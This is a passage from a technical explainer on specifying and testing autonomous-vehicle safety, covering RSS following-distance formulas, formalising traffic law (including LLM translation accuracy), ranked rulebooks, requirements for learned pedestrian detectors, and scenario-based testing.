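1. During the response time, the rear car covers 13.4 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 6.95 m.
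2. It is now travelling at 13.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 14.4 m/s, and needs another 14.4²/(2 × 4) = 25.92 m to stop.
3. The front car travels 13.4²/(2 × 8) = 11.22 m before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room.

The smallest safe distance is therefore 6.95 + 25.92 − 11.22 ≈ 21.7 m. In general, for speeds v(r) and v(f) of the rear and front cars, response time ρ and acceleration a(acc):

d = v(r)·ρ + ½·a(acc)·ρ² + (v(r) + a(acc)·ρ)²/(2·a(rear)) − v(f)²/(2·a(front))

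with d set to zero if the result is negative. When the distance falls below d, the rear car must respond within the time ρ and brake at a(rear) or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than a(front) or drive backwards. They extend the model to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and prove that if everyone followed its rules there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, treats cars travelling in the same direction and cars travelling towards each other as separate cases with separate theorems.

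The proof gives "safe distance" an exact meaning, but the vagueness has moved into the parameters:

| Assumptions | Safe distance at 30 mph |
| --- | --- |
| rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car at 8 m/s², response in 0.5 s | 21.7 m |
| rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 13.0 m |
| rear car at 6 m/s², front car at 10 m/s² | 15.3 m |
| rear car at 6 m/s², response in 1 s | 22.9 m |
| rear car at 6 m/s², front car stops dead | 24.2 m |

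With cars 4.5 m long, a lane carries about 1,840 cars an hour at the 21.7 m spacing and about 2,750 at 13.0 m. A developer therefore has good reason to assume strong brakes. But if the car follows at 13.0 m on a slippery road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the car in front at about 19 mph. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise the trade-off and think regulators should set the parameters.

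Whether a car complies with RSS can depend on what it may assume about hidden pedestrians. A car that had to allow for anything behind every obstacle could hardly move, so RSS lets it rule out "unreasonable" situations, such as a hidden pedestrian stepping into its path from behind a parked vehicle. Under that assumption, a car could pass a parked van at 30 mph, hit a child who stepped out from behind it, and still have obeyed every rule. RSS is mainly about who is responsible for a crash, but a careful and competent driver would also slow down in case a child stepped out, even though the child would be in the wrong.

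### Assumptions about other road users

In April 2022, IEEE, an international engineering association, published IEEE 2846, a standard for such assumptions. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), it lists, for a set of common situations, which aspects of other people's behaviour a safety model must put a limit on. For a car following another vehicle, this is how hard the vehicle in front may brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes walking speed and how quickly the person may change direction. One situation involves hidden road users, but it takes place at a junction, so a developer would have to adapt it to a van in mid-street.

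The standard gives the limits as symbols, without values. The limits must cover whatever is "reasonably foreseeable", defined as technically possible and having a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. A child running out from behind a van clearly qualifies, but the definition doesn't specify how rare an event must be before a developer may ignore it. In early 2022, IEEE knew of only two such values in regulation. Germany allowed the assumption that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN rules on lane keeping classed braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

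IEEE's working group also reviewed 30 documents for measured values. The pedestrian speeds it found range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crossing without signals to 4.6 m/s for the fastest jaywalker in one study, where jaywalkers averaged 1.8 m/s. Another source gives 12.4 m/s, about as fast as any human has ever run. The speed limit derived earlier for passing a parked van with a 2 m gap on a dry road is 22 mph if people step out at 1.5 m/s. It drops to 16 mph if they step out at 1.8 m/s, and no speed is safe if they do so at 4.6 m/s.

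IEEE's working group has since completed an amendment to the standard. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) offers guidance on finding and validating values. Two developers can still comply while using very different values, but both must consider the same list of assumptions, so a reviewer knows what to ask about.

### Translating traffic law

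Some traffic laws are easy to formalise. A speed limit becomes "always speed ≤ limit". Most take more work, and much of the early work came from Matthias Althoff's group in Munich, whose papers on German motorway rules and on intersections feature in the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025). Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, summarise the group's method for motorways as four steps. Here they are for a rule about following distance, as an illustration:

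1. Extract the rule: stay far enough behind to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly.
2. Make it concrete: "far enough" becomes a formula like the one in RSS, with numbers for braking and response time.
3. Define the basic statements: "in the same lane", "behind", "distance at least d".
4. Assemble the formula: always (if the car is behind another vehicle in the same lane, then the distance is at least d).

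This formula also needs an exception for when another car cuts in. The distance suddenly becomes too short through no fault of the car behind, which needs a few seconds to restore it.

Experts have to repeat this work for every country and every change in the law, so researchers have turned to language models. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system, TR2MTL, that used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into temporal logic. Zin and colleagues tried to translate rules without human help. They took 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line, and had GPT-4.1 translate them into a logic programming language. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jian, Yu and colleagues worked with 310 provisions of Chinese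 traffic law, starting by finding the road situations to which each applies.

| Study | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zin and colleagues | examples in simplified legal English | 11 of 20 rules correct (55%) |
| Zin and colleagues | examples in ordinary English | 12 of 20 correct (60%) |
| Zin and colleagues | instructions to reason in four stages | 15 of 20 correct (75%) |
| Jian and colleagues | plain instructions | found 96% of the applicable situations, but only 19% of its matches were right |
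| Jian and colleagues | model with trained markers for each type of situation | found 95%, and 76% of its matches were right |

A quarter of the rules were wrong, which is far too many for a car to act on them unchecked. Some small mistakes had large consequences. In one, the model turned a lane for traffic going straight *or* turning left into a lane for traffic doing both. All three methods failed on a rule that drivers must not start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The programming language also has no built-in way to represent time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban.

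Jian and colleagues then derived driving requirements from the matched provisions, and their method improved on the alternatives by more than a third. However, they scored the results by how closely the text resembled a reference answer, so a requirement with the wrong speed limit could score almost as well as the correct one.

Neither study used a leading model of late 2026, and current ones would probably make fewer logical errors. But a better model can't extract a number that isn't in the law. Zin and colleagues single out "reasonable distance", "safe manner" and "due care". Given such phrases, GPT-4.1 often produced a condition named "safe distance" without defining the distance. Their 20 rules also include a "sufficient distance" and permission to cross the line "only in exceptional cases". Similarly, British driving examiners mark candidates down for undue hesitation, but how much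 hesitation is undue depends on the traffic. Legislators choose such words deliberately so that courts can apply them to unforeseen circumstances.

The difficulty disappears where the law gives a number, as in the German rule against stopping within 3 m of a solid line. Elsewhere, a regulator has to set one, or the developer has to propose and defend one. A court may still decide that a car that satisfied the formula drove without due care.

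### Making "fast" and "comfortable" testable

Speed and comfort are easier to define than safety, because people disagree less about what the words mean. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Goal | What to measure | Possible criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short trips | trip time compared with a careful human driver on the same route at the same hour | on average no more than 15% longer over 200 trips |
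| No needless hesitation | time at a standstill with a clear road ahead | the car moves within 3 s, or the road is no longer clear |
| No needless braking | hard braking when no collision is in prospect | never for longer than 0.5 s |
| No obstruction | time at a standstill in a junction or in front of waiting traffic | never more than 5 s in a junction with a clear exit, or 30 s elsewhere with a clear road |
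| Smooth ride | jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes | below 2 m/s³ except in an emergency |

The criterion for needless braking follows Tuncali and colleagues, who define hard braking as using more than half of the available force. They also forbid pressing and releasing the brake three times in quick succession. Chang and colleagues include progress towards the destination and jerk among their 19 rules. Obstruction should have its own criterion because an average trip time can hide it. Jian and colleagues mention a robotaxi of the Chinese company Baidu that stopped inside an intersection and caused long queues, but one such stop would barely change a fleet's average.

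Safety and comfort conflict less than people might expect if the car plans ahead. When the hidden area behind the van is 12 m away, the stopping-distance formula allows 9.4 m/s, or 21 mph:

v × 0.5 + v²/12 = 12, so v ≈ 9.4 m/s

When the car is closer, the sideways gap limits its speed. With a 2 m gap and people moving at walking pace, the limit is slightly above 21 mph, so the car can keep going at 21 mph past the van. Slowing from 30 mph to 21 mph at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 23 m, so the car has to start braking 35 m before the hidden area. If it waits until 20 m before, it must brake at 5.7 m/s², which is more than half the maximum for most cars and would count as needless braking if nobody was there.

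### Ranking rules that conflict

Planning ahead can't remove every conflict. Chang and colleagues describe two recorded examples. A scooter rider fell into the road in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and almost into oncoming traffic. A Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Both cars left their lane to avoid something, but most people would approve only of the Waymo's maneuver.

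The usual way to handle such conflicts is a weighted sum. Chang and colleagues name several well-known benchmarks, including nuPlan and NAVSIM, that combine collisions, progress and comfort into a single score this way. Suppose a car gets one penalty point for each m/s its highest speed is over the 9.4 m/s limit near parked vans, and one point for each second of travel, so that a lower total is better.

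| Street | At 30 mph | At 21 mph | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One van, 40 m | 4.0 + 3.0 = 7.0 | 0 + 4.3 = 4.3 | 21 mph |
| Ten vans, 400 m | 4.0 + 29.9 = 33.9 | 0 + 42.6 = 42.6 | 30 mph |

The car slows for one van but speeds past ten, where the danger is greater, because the time lost by slowing increases with each van while the penalty stays the same. With a heavier penalty, the same problem occurs on a longer street. Applying the penalty for each van would fix this example, but someone has to notice each such problem before it can be fixed.

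Ranked rules avoid this kind of trade. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for its cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. The drive that does better on a higher rule is preferred, and lower rules count only when the higher ones don't settle the comparison. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules may also be equal in rank or have no ranking between them. If there is no ranking between them, the rulebook may not determine which of two drives was better. Censi and colleagues let developers fill such gaps until every rule has a place in the order.

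If the van's speed limit near hidden areas ranks above trip time, every speed up to 21 mph satisfies the limit, and the best choice is the one with the shortest trip, which is 21 mph on both streets. "Drive safely and fast" now has a single answer, which it lacked at the start. This works only because the safety rule has a threshold. Without one, the slowest speed would always rank first and trip time would never matter.

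Chang and colleagues calculate that 19 rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups, with collisions at the top and progress and comfort at the bottom. They tested the ranking on a public dataset in which people had compared pairs of drives in 92 scenarios. It agreed with the majority preference in 81% of cases, nearly as often as a typical individual does (about 84%). They had to leave out the progress and comfort rules because the data didn't support them. The test therefore shows that people broadly share the ranking of collisions, road position and clearance, but not how they would rank safety against speed.

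The right order also depends on the situation. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default ranking favoured a swerve to restore the clearance, while most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. For an ambulance on duty, progress may reasonably rank above keeping to its side of the road. The exact wording of a rule matters too. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, rather than all of it, to stay on the correct side, the preferred drive changed in 69 comparisons, and a different rule decided the result in 171.

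A ranking also helps testers compare failures. In one simulated junction, the tested car failed to yield and hit a turning vehicle. In another run of the same scene, it avoided the crash by swerving onto the wrong side of the road. Each run broke three rules, so a simple count rates them equal, but under the ranking the collision is worse. Chang and colleagues steer their search for failures by giving each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule outweighs breaking all the others together. The weights do not reflect how badly the car broke each rule.

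The main drawback of a strict ranking is that no gain on a lower rule can justify even a trivial breach of a higher one. If a lorry breaks down in the lane beside a solid white line, and keeping to the correct side ranks above progress, the car will wait behind the lorry until it is towed away. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go round, relying on the "exceptional cases" in which German courts allow it. Developers can write that exception into the rule, perhaps letting the car cross the line after waiting 30 s with a clear view of the oncoming lane, but only if they anticipate the situation. How to rank the rules is largely a question of values, so there is a good case for regulators to settle the main priorities in public and leave the finer ones to developers.

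Even a well-ranked set of rules depends on accurate signals. A simulator provides the exact distance from the car to every pedestrian, but a car on the road has to estimate it. If the car's detector misses a person behind a van, that person is absent from the recorded drive, and the rule "always at least 1 m from a pedestrian" can be marked as satisfied however close the car came to them. IEEE's working group excludes perception errors from the scope of its standard, and RSS constrains the car's behaviour only towards road users that the car has detected or has reason to suspect are there.

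## Setting requirements for software that learns from data

A rule about keeping a metre away from pedestrians works only if the car's software recognises them, and nobody has managed to specify what a pedestrian looks like. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) offers partial specifications. Anything standing up with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this condition misses somebody in a wheelchair or somebody whose head is hidden behind another object. A pedestrian is also almost certainly less than 8 feet tall, but so is a litter bin. Such conditions settle only the easy cases, and they rely on words like "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is.

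Training images cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers every possible input, while a training set is a finite list of examples in which dangerous situations are usually rare. Salay and Czarnecki went through the methods for checking software in ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods become unusable. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, nearly all the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector usually has neither a full specification nor a model that people can interpret.

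Engineers specify a learned component indirectly, through its required error rates, the data it learns from and the image changes it must tolerate.

### Required performance by condition

Kuwajima and colleagues, the DENSO engineers, gave a small example in 2018. They first fix what share of the test data must come from each combination of weather and time of day:

| | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- |
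| Fine | 40% | 30% |
| Rain | 20% | 10% |

Each combination then gets a required confusion matrix, which is a table of how often the model may give each answer for each kind of object:

| Condition | Actual object | Model answers "pedestrian" | Model answers "vehicle" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine day | pedestrian | 90% | 10% |
| Fine day | vehicle | 20% | 80% |
| Rainy night | pedestrian | 85% | 15% |
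| Rainy night | vehicle | 15% | 85% |

Separate matrices prevent good results in easy conditions from hiding bad ones. Suppose a detector recognises 92% of pedestrians in the other three conditions but only 60% on rainy nights. If pedestrians are distributed across the conditions in the same proportions as the images, its average is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 60 = 88.8%, which looks good even though the detector falls 25 percentage points short of the rainy-night requirement.

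The example is incomplete because only two of the four conditions have a matrix, and neither matrix has a column for "nothing detected". A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle will probably still brake, but one that detects nothing will not, so the table omits the most dangerous error for the parked van.

The reasoning behind the numbers is also questionable. Kuwajima and colleagues favour pedestrians on fine days and vehicles on rainy nights, because each is more common in those conditions. This reduces the number of wrong labels. But a car needs more room to stop on a wet road, so a developer who wanted to reduce injuries might well set the stricter pedestrian requirement for rainy nights.

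### Misses that come together

Even a complete set of matrices would describe only single images, but the detector processes a sequence of images as the car approaches the van. The detector in the earlier example misses the pedestrian in 10% of images. If its misses were independent, it would miss five in a row (half a second) in 1 of 100,000 approaches. If each such lapse led to an injury, the injury rate would still be within the limit of 5 per 100,000 encounters. But if the detector misses the pedestrian in every image in 1% of approaches, perhaps because of an umbrella or a dark coat against a dark van, the failure rate is about 1 in 100, or 200 times the limit.

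| Detector | Average misses per frame | Approaches with five misses in a row | Compared with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses are independent | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | one fifth |
| Misses every frame in 1% of approaches, and about 9% of frames in the rest | 10% | 1 in 100 | 200 times |
| Misses every frame in 1% of approaches, and none in the rest | 1% | 1 in 100 | 200 times |

In a test on single images, the first two detectors would get the same score, and the last would score ten times better than either. The requirement therefore has to be stated per approach. For example, it might allow the detector to miss a newly visible pedestrian for half a second in at most 5 of 100,000 approaches.

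A second sensor can help, but its overall failure rate is not enough to determine by how much. To reduce failures from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100,000, the lidar must miss the pedestrian in no more than 1 in 200 of the approaches where the camera fails. If the camera fails because of heavy rain, the lidar may do much worse in those approaches than it does on average.

### Human perception as a yardstick

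Another approach is to require the software to cope with any change to an image that doesn't trouble a person. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how much distortion people can tolerate by asking about 2,000 participants to recognise cars in images with eight kinds of distortion, including frost, blur and altered brightness. They scored the strength of each distortion from 0 (no visible harm) to 1. For frost, they concluded that a model's accuracy should not fall at any strength up to 0.84.

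None of the 13 image-recognition models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. For the widely used model ResNet50, added noise lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. This puts the upper limit of the loss at 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.5 points. The test therefore could not rule out a drop, and the model failed. The worst result was a loss of 8 points under changed contrast. These models are now old, and none was trained on the full range of distortions.

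The method compares a model's performance on distorted images with its performance on clean ones. A detector that finds 60% of pedestrians in clear weather and 60% in frost would pass, so the developer also needs an absolute requirement. The distortions also alter the whole picture, and none simulates a pedestrian partly hidden by an umbrella or a van.

Salay and Czarnecki describe a more general form of the same idea, which they call an invariant. For a detector F, an image I and a change g that should not matter, the requirement is

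F(g(I)) = F(I)

The change g might repaint the van, move the pedestrian slightly or add snow. Engineers can test this without defining what a pedestrian is, but they have to think of the changes.

### Rules for the people who label the data

A detector learns from images in which annotators have drawn boxes around pedestrians, and the annotators also need instructions. If a van's bonnet hides the lower 60% of a person, one annotator may box only the visible part while another boxes the whole estimated body. Testers usually compare two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, and often count a detection as correct if the result is at least 0.5. A detector that boxes only the visible 40% scores 0.4 against a full-body label, so the test records an error even though the detector found the person.

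Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose two documents to prevent such confusion. The first is a "negotiation card" on which the carmaker, its supplier and the annotation company agree on goals and thresholds. In their example of emergency braking in cities, annotators must label more than 99% of road users, and the data team may reject a batch for missed road users. At least 5% of the road users must be more than half hidden, and at least 5% must be children.

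The second document turns these agreements into rules, each with a trigger, an action, a reason and a check. For a partly hidden pedestrian, the annotator must box the full estimated body, including where the feet touch the ground, because the software that predicts the person's path needs that point. The annotator must not box a reflection in a shop window, since labelling it might teach the car to brake when nothing is there.

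Peng and colleagues checked the scheme against an existing list of 18 types of annotation error with 44 root causes. The card addresses 29 of the causes and the individual rules address 18, with some overlap. This suggests that many labelling errors begin with poor agreement between companies. However, they did not measure whether annotators who follow the rules make fewer mistakes.

### AMLAS and the SMIRK braking system

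AMLAS, a process developed at the University of York, links requirements, data and tests into one argument that a learned component is safe. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all of it to SMIRK, an automatic braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. Its radar reports an object ahead, a learned detector decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian, and a "safety cage" rejects images that look unlike the training data. The six stages went as follows:

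1. **Scope.** SMIRK drives on country roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. There are no parked vans.
2. **Requirements.** The team started from "brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" and derived numerical limits for the detector.
3. **Data.** The images had to cover pedestrians from standing still to running at 15 km/h, at distances of 10 to 100 m. Boxes could be at most 10% larger than necessary. The team simulated 4,928 scenes with people and 100 with shapes such as cones.
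4. **Training.** The detector learned from three of the simulator's eight human figures.
5. **Verification.** Engineers who had not helped to build the model tested it on three figures it had never seen: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.
6. **Deployment.** The team ran the complete system in simulated encounters.

The verification results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
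| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians correctly located within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues give two different limits for the last row, which covers correlated misses. The written requirement allows 1% of the five-frame runs to contain two or more misses, while their table of results allows 3%. The complete component's rate is 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit, but they conclude that it meets every requirement.

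As intended, the safety cage cut false detections, from 330 to 23, but it also raised the share of nearby pedestrians missed about eighteenfold. Over all distances it added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them (92%) involved the construction worker. The cage was trained on figures in casual and business clothes, so it presumably classified him as an anomaly. Once it has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single mistake causes repeated misses. It also examines only objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, so it cannot recover pedestrians that the detector missed.

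In the 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking as early as possible every time, but the car still hit two pedestrians. One was running towards the car from 20 m away and was hit at almost the car's full speed of 16 m/s (36 mph). The test counted as a pass because the requirement was to start braking, not to avoid a collision.

It is also unclear why 93% should be safe enough. The team took the figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but did not derive it from a limit on injuries. The results included partly visible pedestrians only at the edge of the image, and the system found just 78% of them with the cage switched on. The main value of AMLAS seems to be that it made all these weaknesses easy to find, because the team had to publish 34 pieces of evidence that an outsider can compare.

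### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the car industry's specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and, like AMLAS, covers requirements, data, training, testing and operation. Developers must trace every safety requirement to data requirements and back, and must re-approve a modified AI system before releasing it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the learned model, while ISO 26262 still applies to an ordinary program that prepares the model's inputs, even if that program is part of the same AI system.

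Qualcomm engineers work through an example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. They start from the requirement that a car use several kinds of sensor to make sure it is inside its ODD, and derive illustrative limits for the learned module that checks this:

- Its accuracy may fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is 5 m out.
- It must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
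- Its accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural roads.
- If its confidence drops below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 ms.

The second limit shows that such numbers need care. If the module gives an answer five times a second, it gives 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the other half of the requirement allows one. The two halves are consistent only if "one false classification" can mean a single error lasting six minutes, and a car can travel a long way outside its ODD in that time.

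A more basic gap comes earlier. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the acceptable risk for the vehicle has already been broken down into error rates for the component, which has not happened for Level 3 systems. For the van, the developer would first have to derive a detection requirement from the limit of 5 injuries per 100,000 encounters, which is hard because the misses are correlated.

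Newer kinds of model, such as large language models, cause further problems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines their use in vehicles and finds the remedies in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on whether a model's behaviour matches human values. The delay before a model answers is also a problem. Nolte and colleagues add that standards define AI differently, so engineers may struggle to tell which rules apply.

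### Requirements that fall behind the software

Both processes rely on the written requirements keeping up with the model. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed three researchers and 13 practitioners from car companies and their suppliers, and found that requirements often don't keep up. They call this backlog "requirements debt". A team may retrain a model and change its behaviour without updating the documents that describe it. Tests of the new behaviour also fall behind. When a supplier changes a camera or lidar, engineers may postpone recalibrating the software that combines the sensors' data. Hazard analyses become outdated too, and evidence gathered for one version no longer applies to the next.

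One machine-learning engineer said the main requirement was that whenever something got worse, something more important had to improve. This is a reasonable way to manage a model that changes in many ways at once. But a new version that detects cyclists better and people with umbrellas worse moves risk from one group to another, and a developer who follows the rule informally may never record that decision.

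The interviews show how such debt arises, but they don't establish how common it is or whether it has caused crashes. Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of overdue checks. It would be stricter to block the release of any retrained model until somebody has rerun the tests for every requirement linked to it.

### What the available safeguards guarantee

Since testing can't cover every input, developers also use mathematical proofs and checks that run while the car is driving.

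| Method | What it guarantees | Practical scale in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal verification of the network | the answer is the same for every input in a defined region | small regions around chosen images, for networks with up to millions of parameters |
| Uncertainty estimates | an average error rate on data like those used to calibrate them | full-size networks |
| Runtime monitor | an alarm when the output breaks a written rule | the whole vehicle, for as many rules as engineers can write |
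| Rule-based safeguard | an action that obeys the rule, if the inputs are correct | the whole vehicle |

A typical formal proof takes one image and shows that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to ε cannot alter the model's answer. Kuwajima and colleagues list early tools such as Reluplex, which its inventors demonstrated in 2017 on aircraft networks with 300 neurons each. Later tools handle far larger networks, but the guarantee is still narrow. Moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right can turn a dark pixel at the edge of their coat into a bright one, a much larger change than ε usually allows. Engineers can verify such shifts separately, but only those they have thought to describe. Nobody appears to have published a proof that a full-size perception system finds every pedestrian in its ODD. Faster tools alone would not be enough, because such a proof would also need the missing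 definition of a pedestrian.

Uncertainty estimates are easier to apply, as they need only the model's outputs. In conformal prediction, the model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one in, say, 99% of cases. This guarantee holds only for data similar to the calibration data, and only on average, so the remaining 1% may all be cases of one kind, such as people with umbrellas. A detector also scores only the objects it reports, so a pedestrian it misses completely has no score that could warn the car.

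Runtime monitors check a learned component's outputs against written rules. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one called FAME, which is meant to catch an AI component that fails without an error message and put the system into a safe state. Under ISO 26262, the monitor can count as the safety mechanism, so less depends on the learned component being right. A rule for the van might be that a pedestrian standing in the road cannot vanish within 0.2 s. This would catch a detector that loses track of someone halfway across the road, but not one that never detected them.

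Rule-based safeguards go further by limiting what the car does. In the "safety envelope" pattern described by Salay and Czarnecki, if engineers can't completely specify "is this a pedestrian?", they can substitute the simpler question "is anything there?" and answer it with ordinary code running alongside the learned detector. In another pattern, whenever the detector's confidence is low, the car follows a cautious rule that treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This makes the car brake unnecessarily more often, for example for litter bins.

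The speed limit for passing a parked van is also a safeguard of this kind. It requires the position of the van, the gap beside it and the car's own speed, and it applies before there is a pedestrian to recognise. In the van example, this looks more useful than any of the other methods because it makes safety depend less on the detector. If someone steps out, the car must still detect them in time to stop.

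### When the components disappear

All these component requirements assume that there is a detector to test. An end-to-end system, being a single learned model, may not produce a list of pedestrians at all. Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees had already met requirements written for older designs that contradict such systems. For the van, the changes would be roughly these:

| Requirement | With separate components | With a single learned model |
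| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum speed past the van | measure the car's speed | unchanged |
| Notice a pedestrian within half a second | compare the detector's list with the labels | time how soon the car starts to brake |
| Ignore the colour of the van | compare detections | compare planned paths |
| Correct training data | accurate boxes around people | recordings of good driving |

Requirements on the vehicle's behaviour still apply, as does the limit on injuries per encounter. Invariants also apply, but in a different form. Requirements on detection apply only indirectly and are less useful, because a tester who sees the car brake late can't tell whether it detected the pedestrian late or detected the pedestrian in time and reacted badly. Data requirements become harder to write, because two annotators can agree more easily on where a pedestrian's feet are than on whether a recorded driver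 passed a van well. If most recorded drivers pass vans at 30 mph, the model will probably learn to do the same.

Developers offer other evidence in place of component tests. Some train the model to produce extra outputs that engineers can inspect, such as a map of occupied space or a commentary in words. These outputs help engineers find faults, but they are weak evidence of safety if the driving does not depend on them. The display may show a pedestrian whom the planned path does not avoid. Waymo keeps explicit objects and checks each path in a separate layer, which is a stronger approach because the check can stop the car from following a bad path. Developers also rely on whole-vehicle results from simulation and the road, which are the most direct evidence but require very large numbers of encounters.

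Regulators have only begun to deal with this. In October 2026 Japan submitted a proposal on end-to-end systems to the UN working group on automated driving. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan sees advantages in these systems, including flexible responses to traffic and less need for expensive detailed maps. It is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that the model's behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposes that the group identify the main issues, discuss them and consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules accordingly.

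The proposal doesn't yet contain any such requirements. Reproducibility is probably the easiest of the three concerns to turn into a requirement. For instance, a regulator could require the manufacturer to rerun the car's exact software version on the sensor data recorded before a crash and obtain the same planned path to within 10 cm. Investigators could then remove the van or the umbrella from the recording and rerun the software to see whether the car would have slowed down.

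## Building and running scenario tests

A tester can check how a whole vehicle behaves, without examining its software, by putting it in a traffic situation and measuring what it does. The hard part is choosing the situations, because even one description, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van", covers an unlimited number of them.

### From a description to a test case

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, defined three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario describes events in words, so that experts can discuss them. A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable parameters and gives each a range, sometimes with probabilities or conditions that link parameters. A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter and is the only kind a tester can run. According to *On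 Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), concrete scenarios came first, because simulators needed them, and engineers then added logical scenarios to draw many concrete ones from the same description.

For the van, the functional scenario might be: "The car drives straight along a city street past a van parked at the kerb, and a pedestrian steps out from behind the van into its path." The other two levels could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

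| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car's speed 60 m before the van | 10–30 mph when dry, 10–20 mph in rain | 25 mph |
| Pedestrian's speed | 1–4.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Pedestrian's direction, relative to the car's path | 60–120° | 90° |
| Distance ahead of the bumper when the pedestrian comes into view | 3–40 m | 17 m |
| Sideways gap the road allows between car and van | 1–2.5 m | 2 m |
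| Light at the road surface | 5–50,000 lux | 10,000 lux |
| Rain | 0–7.6 mm/h | none |

Menzel and colleagues add that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only once somebody specifies the expected behaviour and the test equipment. Here the car must not touch the pedestrian, and the equipment might be a dummy on a motorised platform.

The car partly controls its own speed, so a test that forces it past the van at 25 mph leaves out its decision to slow down, as the reference-driver tests also do. It is better to set the speed well before the van, let the car drive itself from there, and release the dummy when the bumper is 17 m away. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) similarly notes that the outcome of a concrete scenario remains hypothetical, because the scenario does not specify what the tested car does.

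Even a coarse selection of values produces many tests. Five car speeds, five pedestrian speeds, six distances, four gaps and three light levels make 1,800 concrete scenarios. Covering every *pair* of values at least once takes only about 30, but those 30 may leave out the most dangerous combination: a fast car, a narrow gap and a running child.

### Where scenarios come from and what they cover

*A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) divides methods for finding scenarios into knowledge-based methods, in which experts work from standards, specifications and accident data, and data-driven methods, which extract scenarios from recordings. In *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*, Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues (2023) warn that people use "scenario generation" to mean both extracting scenarios from recorded driving and varying the parameters of existing ones, although the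 two produce different kinds of results.

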